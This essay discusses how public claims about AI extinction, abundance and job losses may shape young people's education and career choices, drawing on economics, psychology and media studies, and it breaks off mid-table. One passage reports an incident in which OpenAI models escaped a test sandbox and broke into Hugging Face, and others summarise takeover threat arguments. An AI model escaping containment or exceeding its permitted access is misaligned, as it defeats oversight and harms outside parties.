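# Extinction warnings and promises of abundance: how public talk about AI affects young people's choices

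## What the warnings and the promises say, and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people who develop AI, and some who want its development stopped, have made sweeping public claims about its effects. Some warn that it could cause human extinction. Some expect it to cure most diseases and make the world far richer. There are also forecasts that AI will take over a great many jobs, starting with the office jobs that people take straight after college.

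Most of these claims concern systems much more capable than the chatbots of 2022. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence* usually means AI well beyond the best human minds. Neither term has an agreed test, so people can agree about what the newest system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### The extinction warning

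An *extinction warning* is a public claim that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It put "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war and asked the world to make reducing it a priority. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but Meta's leaders had not.

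The sentence is short and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it in good faith, as could someone who expects the worst. Signing did not commit anyone to stop building AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, compared the moment to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and asked for guardrails and institutions.

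In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that developers can't precisely choose what an AI system ends up pursuing, because they train modern systems rather than writing them line by line. They argue that a superintelligence that pursued something other than human welfare would have no reason to keep people alive and would be far too capable for people to stop. They therefore call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. The book came out on 16 September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller.

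The title is conditional, though. Both men think that governments and companies can still decline to build such a machine, and part of the book is about what survival would take. Someone who hears only "everyone dies" hears a prophecy and misses that the two men are trying to prevent it.

### The abundance promise

An *abundance promise* is a public claim that advanced AI will soon bring cures, wealth and freedom from necessary work. The most detailed one is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he summarizes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it could work on a task alone for days or weeks. Its owners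 could run millions of copies at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei bases his medical estimate on a view of how biology advances. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress. One of his examples is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. He also thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes in general. If he is right, adding a huge number of brilliant researchers should speed up discovery a lot. He guesses at a factor of ten or more, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals grow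 at their own speed and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

From this he derives several results, including prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei, who trained in biology, calls the factor of ten a guess. He warns that his list of cures has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly prove wrong in its details. He also describes what happens if everything goes right, and his timeline starts only when powerful AI exists, which in 2024 he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later. Headlines that reduce the claim to curing cancer tend to omit these conditions.

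Altman's version is shorter and broader. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go, but expects people to find new things to do, and suggests that a farmer from a thousand years ago would see today's office work as a game. Altman therefore makes a weaker form of the third abundance promise, freedom from necessary work, in which people will still have jobs and find them important, but little will depend on them.

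By the summer of 2026, Altman thought the world had entered the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to predict. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told a podcast, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He called the prospect "hugely positive". Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, argued that the singularity had not yet arrived, because AI was not setting its own goals and could not sustain itself.

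### The job-loss forecast

A *job-loss forecast* is a public claim that AI will remove many jobs, often entry-level ones, within a stated time. The most debated one is also Amodei's. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

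The process that Axios described, drawing on Amodei and others, most affects people who don't yet have a job. Companies first stop advertising new posts, then stop refilling posts that people leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks independently. A 22-year-old looking for work would notice the first stage at once, while a 45-year-old with a job might notice nothing until the third. The remedies that Axios collected alongside the interview include telling people plainly that some jobs are so vulnerable "that it's worth reflecting on your career path now".

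This forecast of mass unemployment differs from the extinction warnings, though both are alarming and Amodei has a part in both. Mass unemployment would leave everyone alive, and it could arrive together with the promised cures. Amodei described a future with cancer cured, the economy growing at 10% a year, and a fifth of people out of work. The difference matters for understanding young people's choices, because a student who gives up computer science because programmers can't find work has reacted to a claim about the labour market, and may have no opinion on whether AI will kill anybody.

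The early evidence does not support the forecast. In July 2026, fourteen months into the forecast period, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's repeated warnings and noted that his framing had shifted considerably over the year. The longest version of the forecast runs to May 2030, so it is too early to call it false. The national unemployment rate can also stay flat while new graduates struggle. Still, anyone who changed course in 2025 because they expected a collapse within a year or so was acting on a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

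### Why the same people make both claims

Some of the same people issue the warnings and make the promises. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and published his essay on abundance two years later. The first step of his plan in that essay is to "solve the alignment problem", which means making sure that AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term. Amodei signed the same statement and then wrote the most detailed promise of cures. In January 2026 he followed it with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning about AI's imminent risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged it a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings.

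In September 2026 Amodei made both claims in the same piece. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, opened with the belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which means between 2031 and 2036, and a few paragraphs later called on the industry to slow down. In 2024 he had written that the cures might come in those same years, but he presented this as an aggressive timetable that depended on powerful AI arriving early. By 2026 he presented it simply as what he believed could happen.

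The argument connecting the two claims is that an AI able to cure diseases quickly would also be able to do great harm. Amodei thinks quick cures would require more than a tool that analyses data. They would require something like a virtual biologist that can invent methods, run experiments through laboratory robots, and work for weeks without supervision, in a great many copies at once. Such a system could be dangerous if somebody asked it for a biological weapon, or if its training left it with aims its developers never intended. The skills needed to find a vaccine are largely the same as those needed to design a pathogen, and a system that can operate any computer program can also attack computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that because AI captures the power of thought, it can bring about "great good *and* great ill", as the human mind can.

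The promised benefits and the danger grow together because both depend on how capable AI becomes. Someone who expects AI to remain a modest office tool has little reason to believe in either. Taking the promised cures seriously means accepting most of the assumptions behind the warnings.

A system that could do terrible harm won't necessarily do it, and the serious disagreement is over whether its developers can keep it under control. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no developer, however careful, should try to build such a system. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s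 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei keeps opening his essays with AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that all will be well if everyone does their job. That seems a fair complaint about the essay's opening, where Amodei lists what safety depends on but does not show that developers can achieve it for systems much stronger than today's.

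Amodei has also explained why he usually talks more about risk. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits whatever he says, as he wrote in 2024, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. He added that a company chief who dwells on the wonders of his own product can sound like a propagandist. (Some critics suspect the opposite, that the warnings are themselves a kind of marketing.)

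### The state of the debate in December 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Two organisations behind Lean, the language in which a computer checks such proofs, endorsed the result a day later, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). In 2024 Amodei listed proving unsolved theorems as one of the marks of powerful AI, so the proof lends some support to his hopeful medical forecast. That support is limited because mathematics doesn't require the animal studies and clinical trials that he expects to slow biology. Yudkowsky saw the same event as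 a cause for alarm. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, because methods that make AI good at anything testable should also make it good at improving AI.

People who warn about AI could point to an incident in July. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment meant to hold them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot". The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei wrote in September that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned,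 might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. On 30 November, in Part 2 of his essay, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and set speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also disclosed that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

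A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will finish it in 2030. Amodei's job forecast period ends that year, about a year before the earliest date in his range for curing most major diseases. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the same student's whole career depends on whether somebody builds a superintelligence first. Some students have already left college and named extinction as a reason, but a few departures are weak evidence about the millions who enrolled as usual. Does this talk change what young people study, what work they look for, and which tools they are willing to use?

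## How hopes and fears about a technology could change behaviour

A claim about AI could draw a student into a new field, frighten them into acting or into avoiding the issue, or change their estimate of whether four years of study will pay off. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have theories about each of these effects. They developed most of these theories before ChatGPT and for quite different subjects, such as animal organs and sunscreen. The theories disagree in places about who will change course and in which direction.

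### Promises that recruit before there are results

A new technology needs money and staff before anyone can show that it works, when its backers can offer little but promises. The *sociology of expectations* is the study of the effects these promises have in the meantime. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, but its central idea is older. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, urged researchers to look *at* the future instead of into it. They meant that people use forecasts in the present to raise money, coordinate work and cope with uncertainty, and that a forecast can serve these purposes whether or not it comes true.

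Suppose a laboratory announces that a treatment is on its way. Investors, regulators and doctoral students take this as a reason to commit themselves, and each commitment makes the next one look safer. The sociologist Harro van Lente described the promise as a kind of tacit contract, because the people who acted on it now expect delivery. If the results don't come, the money goes elsewhere and the field's reputation suffers, as happened in parts of medical biotechnology. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied this since 2002, holds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what a field eventually delivers. (*Hype* here means expectations stated more strongly than the evidence supports, and they can be fearful as well as hopeful.)

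Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal tissues and organs in human surgery. Animals had looked like a convenient supply of donor organs, but two competing concerns then arose. A patient's body might reject an organ from an animal too different from a human, and diseases might cross over from animals that were too similar. Brown and Michael interviewed scientists, surgeons and policymakers, ran focus groups with the public, and asked people how their expectations had changed. People routinely compared the field with others, such as gene therapy, and used their memories of old promises to judge new ones. Brown and Michael also link distance from the research, in time or place, with a tendency to play down its uncertainty.

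Applied to students, the theory predicts that a promise of abundance will attract them to a field before the jobs exist. It should attract outsiders most, since they hear the conclusion without the doubts. Amodei's list of cures, for example, reached more people than his warning that its details would prove wrong. Students also take a risk that most investors don't, because an investor can sell shares in an afternoon, while a student who enrols at the height of the enthusiasm graduates four years later, when the field may have changed. Students who remember an earlier promise that failed should be harder to recruit.

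The theory's weakness is that it fits too many outcomes. It is compatible with both success and disappointment, and it gives no estimate of how many people a promise will influence. Brown and Michael themselves caution that a picture of the future differs from its actual effects. Disappointment does not always follow a promise. Amodei's 2024 list of what powerful AI would do included proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does. The theory also covers fear. Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates on embryology, in which speakers used both hopeful and fearful rhetoric, and the hopeful rhetoric was harder to attack. An extinction warning could therefore recruit people too, for instance into research on preventing extinction.

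### Threats that people can and cannot do something about

Public health campaigners have long known that frightening people sometimes works and sometimes backfires. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain the difference. In this model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat doesn't seem serious, they do nothing. If it does, they then judge *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

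When people think they can deal with a threat, they try to control the danger, for example by buying sunscreen. When they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines which of these two ways they react. They switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when the threat begins to outweigh their confidence that they can do anything about it, which Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, calls the critical point. For someone with moderate confidence, a stronger warning helps up to that point and then suddenly does harm.

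Two of Witte's examples show the roles of threat and efficacy separately. In 1988 US health authorities said that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Efficacy was high, because the test was cheap and the problem fairly easy to fix, but hardly anyone responded. People assumed that their own homes were fine, so few felt threatened. After the Chernobyl accident the threat was obvious, and European governments tried to make it seem smaller by reassuring people about their own reactors. A poll near two French nuclear sites suggests that these messages focused on the wrong information. On average, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened.

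Witte puts fallout from nuclear weapons among the hazards that people both dread and poorly understand, for which threat is high and efficacy low. Extinction by AI seems to belong in this group too. The 2023 statement called for the world to make the risk a priority, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but a nineteen-year-old can't do either. The model therefore predicts that most young people who take an extinction warning seriously will avoid the subject or become fatalistic, while the few who believe they can help, perhaps by working on AI safety, will change their plans a great deal. Students can respond to a job-loss forecast by choosing another course, so on this theory it should change more students' choices than an extinction warning does, even though extinction is far worse.

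This model should be applied with caution because it comes mainly from research on health messages, where both the danger and the remedy are personal. Witte also counts angry protest against a nearby reactor as a way of managing fear. That seems wrong for dangers that only governments can remove, since protest may be the most effective action a private person can take. Finally, a college's enrolment records do not show whether a student who carries on as before never heard the warning, disbelieved it, or was too frightened to think about it.

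### A degree as an investment

Economists often treat a degree as an investment, in which a student pays for several years and then earns more than they otherwise would. If the student believes the extra earnings might stop, the degree is worth less to them, and economists can calculate how much less.

Let C be the yearly cost of four years of study, including the wages the student gives up, and let P be the extra pay per year afterwards. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later money counts for less than money now. Finally, let h be the yearly chance that the payoff ends for good, because of extinction or because AI has taken over the work. Then:

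Net value = P·e^(−4(r+h))/(r+h) − C·(1−e^(−4(r+h)))/(r+h)

The first part is today's value of the extra pay, which starts after four years. The second is today's value of the costs. The table uses illustrative figures of $20,000 for P, $35,000 for C and 3% for r.

| Yearly chance that the payoff ends (h) | Chance that it has ended within ten years | Net value of the degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | about +$459,000 |
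| 1% | 10% | about +$297,000 |
| 5% | 39% | about +$62,000 |
| 10% | 63% | about −$18,000 |

The degree's value reaches zero when h is about 8.3%, which means a 56% chance that the payoff ends within ten years. So a student has to be quite pessimistic before the degree stops paying. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. If a student spread that 10% evenly over the next twenty years and assumed the same yearly risk afterwards, the degree would still be worth about $362,000.

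These sums assume that the premium stays at $20,000 and ends only if the catastrophe or the automation comes, that the risk is the same every year, and that the student cares only about expected money. The endless premium is the least realistic assumption, since people retire. With a 40-year career, the top figure drops to about $281,000. The bottom figure hardly changes, because someone who expects a 10% risk every year gives almost no weight to pay forty years away.

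The cost and premium used above are at least in a realistic range. With no risk, they give a return of about 11.3% a year, close to the 12.5% that the New York Fed (2025), a branch of the US central bank, estimated for the typical graduate. A 12.5% return would raise the break-even risk from 8.3% to 9.5% a year. But the bank also found that a degree may not be worth it for at least a quarter of graduates. According to CBS News, it put the total cost of a four-year degree at $180,000, compared with the $140,000 used above, and calculated that taking six years cuts the median return to 7%. At that return, a risk of only 4% a year would cancel the gain. If warnings change behaviour in this way, they should first affect students for whom a degree was already barely worth the cost.

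Extinction and automation both go into h, but they affect different choices. Extinction would end the payoff from every subject, so expecting it is a reason to study less, or for a shorter time, but not a financial reason to choose nursing over computer science. Automation would end the payoff from only some occupations, which is a reason to switch subjects. It could also encourage study, because a school-leaver who can't find an entry-level job gives up less income by enrolling. Switching subjects is therefore more consistent with expecting job losses, and leaving education altogether with expecting extinction.

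Some of the best evidence that people make this kind of calculation comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal disorder of the nervous system. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who started with the same odds of having the mutation and found that those who turned out to have it completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly 10% less college attendance. In Chow and colleagues' summary of the study, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

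People also invest more in their future when they expect to live longer. Chow and colleagues review a study by Baranov and Kohler, which found that the arrival of an AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives and led people to save more and spend more on education. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each additional year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%. In another study in Malawi, researchers told people that they would probably live longer than they thought, and they invested more in farming and livestock. This experiment is the closest to the AI case because it changed only what people believed. Still, I expect students to respond much less to an extinction warning than people do to a genetic test result, because a test result is definite information about their own body, while the warning is one side of a dispute among experts.

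### Why expecting plenty can work like expecting doom

Chow and colleagues argue that believing either the extinction warning or the abundance promise gives people less reason to save. People save to have money later, when they expect to need it more. Someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings, and someone who expects to be rich whatever happens has little use for them, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

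If enough people think like this, they lend less and borrow more, and interest rates rise. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, gives the rate as r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience (including the risk that they won't be alive), g is the growth rate of their consumption, and σ is how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ at 1%. Growth of 1% a year then gives an interest rate of 2%, and the 30% growth that they use to define transformative AI gives 31%. A higher risk of extinction also raises the interest rate, because it raises ρ.

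The same reasoning applies to the degree, because only the sum of r and h matters in that formula. Amodei described to Axios a future in which the economy grows at 10% a year. By the Ramsey rule, a student who expects to share in that growth should discount later money at 11%, which makes the degree in the table worth about $4,000. A student who keeps r at 3% but sees an 8% yearly risk of extinction gets the same figure. The hopeful student and the fearful one therefore both have almost no financial reason to enrol.

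This depends on the premium staying at $20,000 while everything else grows. If graduates' extra pay grew along with the economy, the larger premium would exactly offset the heavier discounting (when σ is 1), and the optimist should still enrol. So abundance weakens the case for a degree only if it comes from something other than the graduate's own work, as it would under the promise of freedom from necessary work. The promised cures should have the opposite effect, since the evidence from Malawi and Sri Lanka suggests that people should want more education if they will live to 150.

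Chow and colleagues list further exceptions. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, or if people care mainly about having more than their neighbours, extra money stays valuable in a rich world and people still have a reason to save. Uncertainty about whether growth will come can also make people save more, as a precaution. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models another reason to build up wealth before AI takes over work. The income from that work then goes to whoever controls the AI, in shares that depend on how wealthy each household was when the technology arrived. But a student who believed this might still skip a degree, since four years of costs would leave them poorer if the technology arrived soon.

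Bond markets offer a partial test of the simple theory, and so far they don't behave as it predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Investors may have begun to expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or the gains from AI may be going to wealthy households that save a lot. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, likewise found that AI news can't explain why estimates of the long-run real interest rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, because those estimates fell in the days around AI news.

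In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, one of the three economists who made the interest-rate argument, took the level of rates as a sign that markets don't expect 30% growth soon. He added that people in San Francisco who do expect it are moving tens of billions of dollars and "their own human capital" because of that belief. This counts against the idea that people who expect rapid growth stop investing, since many of them have invested more, in AI itself.

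A student could do the same. A degree may be the way into a job building AI or making it safer, and for that student the premium could be large even if it doesn't last long. Someone who thinks their work might lower the risk of extinction has a reason to study that no formula with a fixed h can include. Study also has value besides pay, since students make friends and some like the subject. Even at a 10% yearly risk, a student who would value the college years themselves at just under $6,000 a year breaks even, and that value doesn't depend on surviving until 2060. Students who enrol can also drop out later if the news gets worse.

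### The argument that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think that extinction warnings work as advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. The theories so far assume that people take the warnings as warnings. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a version of the critics' argument. In his reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the editorial's claim that the spectre of all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

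The argument that extinction warnings are marketing needs several premises. Extinction talk has to increase hype and investment, and it has to help company chiefs dominate the debate over AI policy, where they can argue for regulating themselves. The companies must also issue the warnings *because* of these benefits. Many people also conclude that the warnings are false, which is a further step.

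Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test the first two premises as part of a wider argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms. They accept that investment grew alongside the warnings. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, increased nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry. Some of the warnings also don't make AI products look impressive, since they concern the misuse of fairly ordinary AI to make biological weapons.

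Swoboda and colleagues are also unconvinced by the premise about self-regulation. Company chiefs signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and others with nothing to sell. Powerful industries have often dominated policy debates, but tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the dangers of their products. A company that tells governments its product might kill everyone is taking a risky route to avoiding regulation. They also point to a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to do that.

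This is a good reply to the strong version of the argument, but it doesn't refute a weaker one. Swoboda and colleagues analyse arguments and have no data on what investors were thinking, so finding "no evidence" that warnings drew in money doesn't show that they didn't. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and so has a side in the dispute. A company chief could also believe a warning and still benefit from giving it. Amodei's proposed law would impose outside testing on Anthropic, which doesn't look like an attempt to escape regulation, but a critic could answer that a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small rival.

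None of this settles whether the danger is real. Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares critics who attack the motives of those giving the warnings with the managers who overruled their engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. He thinks motives matter only where they affect whether the advice is credible. Price says the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which is his reply to the objection that anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough catastrophe. The marketing argument also hardly applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell but want nobody to build the product.

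A company's motive for giving a warning matters less for young people's behaviour than how they take the warning. If warnings work as advertising, students who hear them should become keener to use AI tools and to work for the companies that make them. If students instead come to believe that the warnings are *only* advertising, they would fall, in Witte's model, among the people who reject a frightening message because they feel manipulated, and they should carry on much as before.

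## Whether news coverage is really split between doom and utopia

A warning or a promise can only change the plans of students who come across it. Several research groups have counted what newspapers and social media users publish about AI, and most of it concerns products, research, business, jobs, bias, privacy and fakes rather than extinction or abundance.

### How often the news mentions extinction

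*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news sites in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that reported any harm from AI and summarise each harm. It found 16,312, about 38% of the total. Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

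Of those 16,312 articles, 7.2% mentioned an existential risk (human extinction, loss of control over AI, or AI that works against human interests). More articles mentioned economic harms such as lost jobs (25.3%) and deception or manipulation, especially in politics (18.5%). Privacy and discrimination each came up in about 13%. One article can report several harms. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%.

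These percentages leave out the articles that reported no harm. Of all 42,853 articles, about 2.8% reported an existential risk and about 9.6% an economic harm. Someone who read one random article from this collection each day would come across an existential risk about ten times a year and an economic harm about 35 times. Existential risk is therefore a minority topic in the news, but a regular reader would have heard of it.

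The 2.8% is a rough figure. GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category, and errors at that rate can substantially distort a small share. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from getting nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. The collection stops before Amodei's job-loss forecast, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Hugging Face break-in, so the share could well be higher now.

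Using GPT-4o, Allaham and colleagues found about 16,100 articles that reported some effect of AI but no harmful one, so purely favourable articles seem to have been about as common as articles that mentioned a harm. They did not sort the favourable effects by type, so they give no figure for cures or abundance, and a favourable effect might have been anything from a cancer treatment to faster customer service.

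### What newspapers covered before ChatGPT

*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analysed 3,098 articles published before ChatGPT, from January 2010 to May 2021, in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A program grouped articles with similar words, giving extra weight to words that were common in one article but rare in the others. This produced 14 groups, which the researchers named based on the top ten words in each. People who checked 210 of the articles agreed with the program about 90% of the time.

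The biggest groups of articles were about robots in culture, with 691, and research, with 564. Healthcare had 101 and the automation of labour 93. No group was about extinction or general abundance. Articles could still have mentioned either, because the program put each article into only one group, so a business story with a warning halfway down would count as business. Nguyen and Hekman also searched the text for four risks, which did not include extinction. Bias came up in about 30% of articles and surveillance in about 24%, ahead of cybercrime and disinformation.

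*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used a much smaller sample, which three graduate students read and coded. It consisted of 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common cost, in 53%, was that AI didn't work well enough. Medical benefits appeared in 16%, mass job losses in only five articles, and a threat to humanity's existence in "a few". Nine in ten articles focused on the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be complaining about hype.

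| Study | Articles | Period | Extinction or loss of control | Medicine | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 | 2010 to May 2021 | no group of its own | 3% | 3% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 | July 2021 to June 2022 | a few articles | 16% | 2% (mass job losses) |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 | January 2022 to October 2024 | 3% | not counted | up to 10% (all economic harms) |

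The rows don't form a trend, because Nguyen and Hekman counted what an article was mainly about, while the others counted anything it mentioned. Still, extinction is rare in all three. None of them has a separate figure for cheating at school or college, which is probably the AI story closest to a student's own life.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that an article's tone varied with the people it quoted. Where everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles stressed benefits, compared with 12% where nobody quoted had such a stake. Journalists may choose sources to suit a story they already have in mind, so the quotations needn't have caused the difference, but the sociology of expectations would predict this pattern. The grandest claims usually took up only a sentence or two, and came from people in the industry.

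Coverage after ChatGPT's launch seems to have stayed fairly sober, at least at first. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 found reporting more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. Some of the excitement is how newspapers write about any new technology. British news describes generative AI as revolutionary, and *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) found the same description in earlier coverage of big data, the analysis of very large collections of records.

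### Tweets and videos

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, compared 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 with about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, which run to April 2023. Their program groups words that are used in similar ways. Existential risk is one of dozens of topics they list, along with chips, surgery, robot vacuum cleaners, bias, job replacement and the Hollywood strike. The list shows how varied the talk is, but not that each topic was equally common.

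The words closest to the centre of the existential-risk topic on Twitter were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so people used "utopia" in similar contexts to "wipe out". The hopeful and fearful extremes seem to be part of the same conversation, at least on Twitter, as one would expect if both depend on how capable AI becomes.

Newspapers and verified accounts are a poor guide to what a nineteen-year-old sees on a phone, and there is much less research on video. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared how news outlets, the research press, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit present the use of language models (the systems behind chatbots) in health. The tone on YouTube was significantly more positive than on the other channels. Descriptions of the models were more humanlike on TikTok than in the news, and more humanlike in the news than on YouTube. A young person who mostly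 watches YouTube may therefore get a more positive view of medical AI than one who reads a newspaper, but the comparison can't show how often either sees a video about extinction.

None of these studies recorded who read or watched the material. A front-page story and a brief item each count as one article, even if a thousand times as many people saw the first. Vicsek and colleagues add that audiences rarely just adopt a journalist's frame, and that their education, values and experience of the subject all affect how they interpret the coverage. Counting articles would not show whether a student had read forty of them about job losses and ignored them all, or had dropped a course after watching one video.

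### Hopes and fears that are older than computers

People paired hopes and fears about thinking machines long before there were chatbots. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
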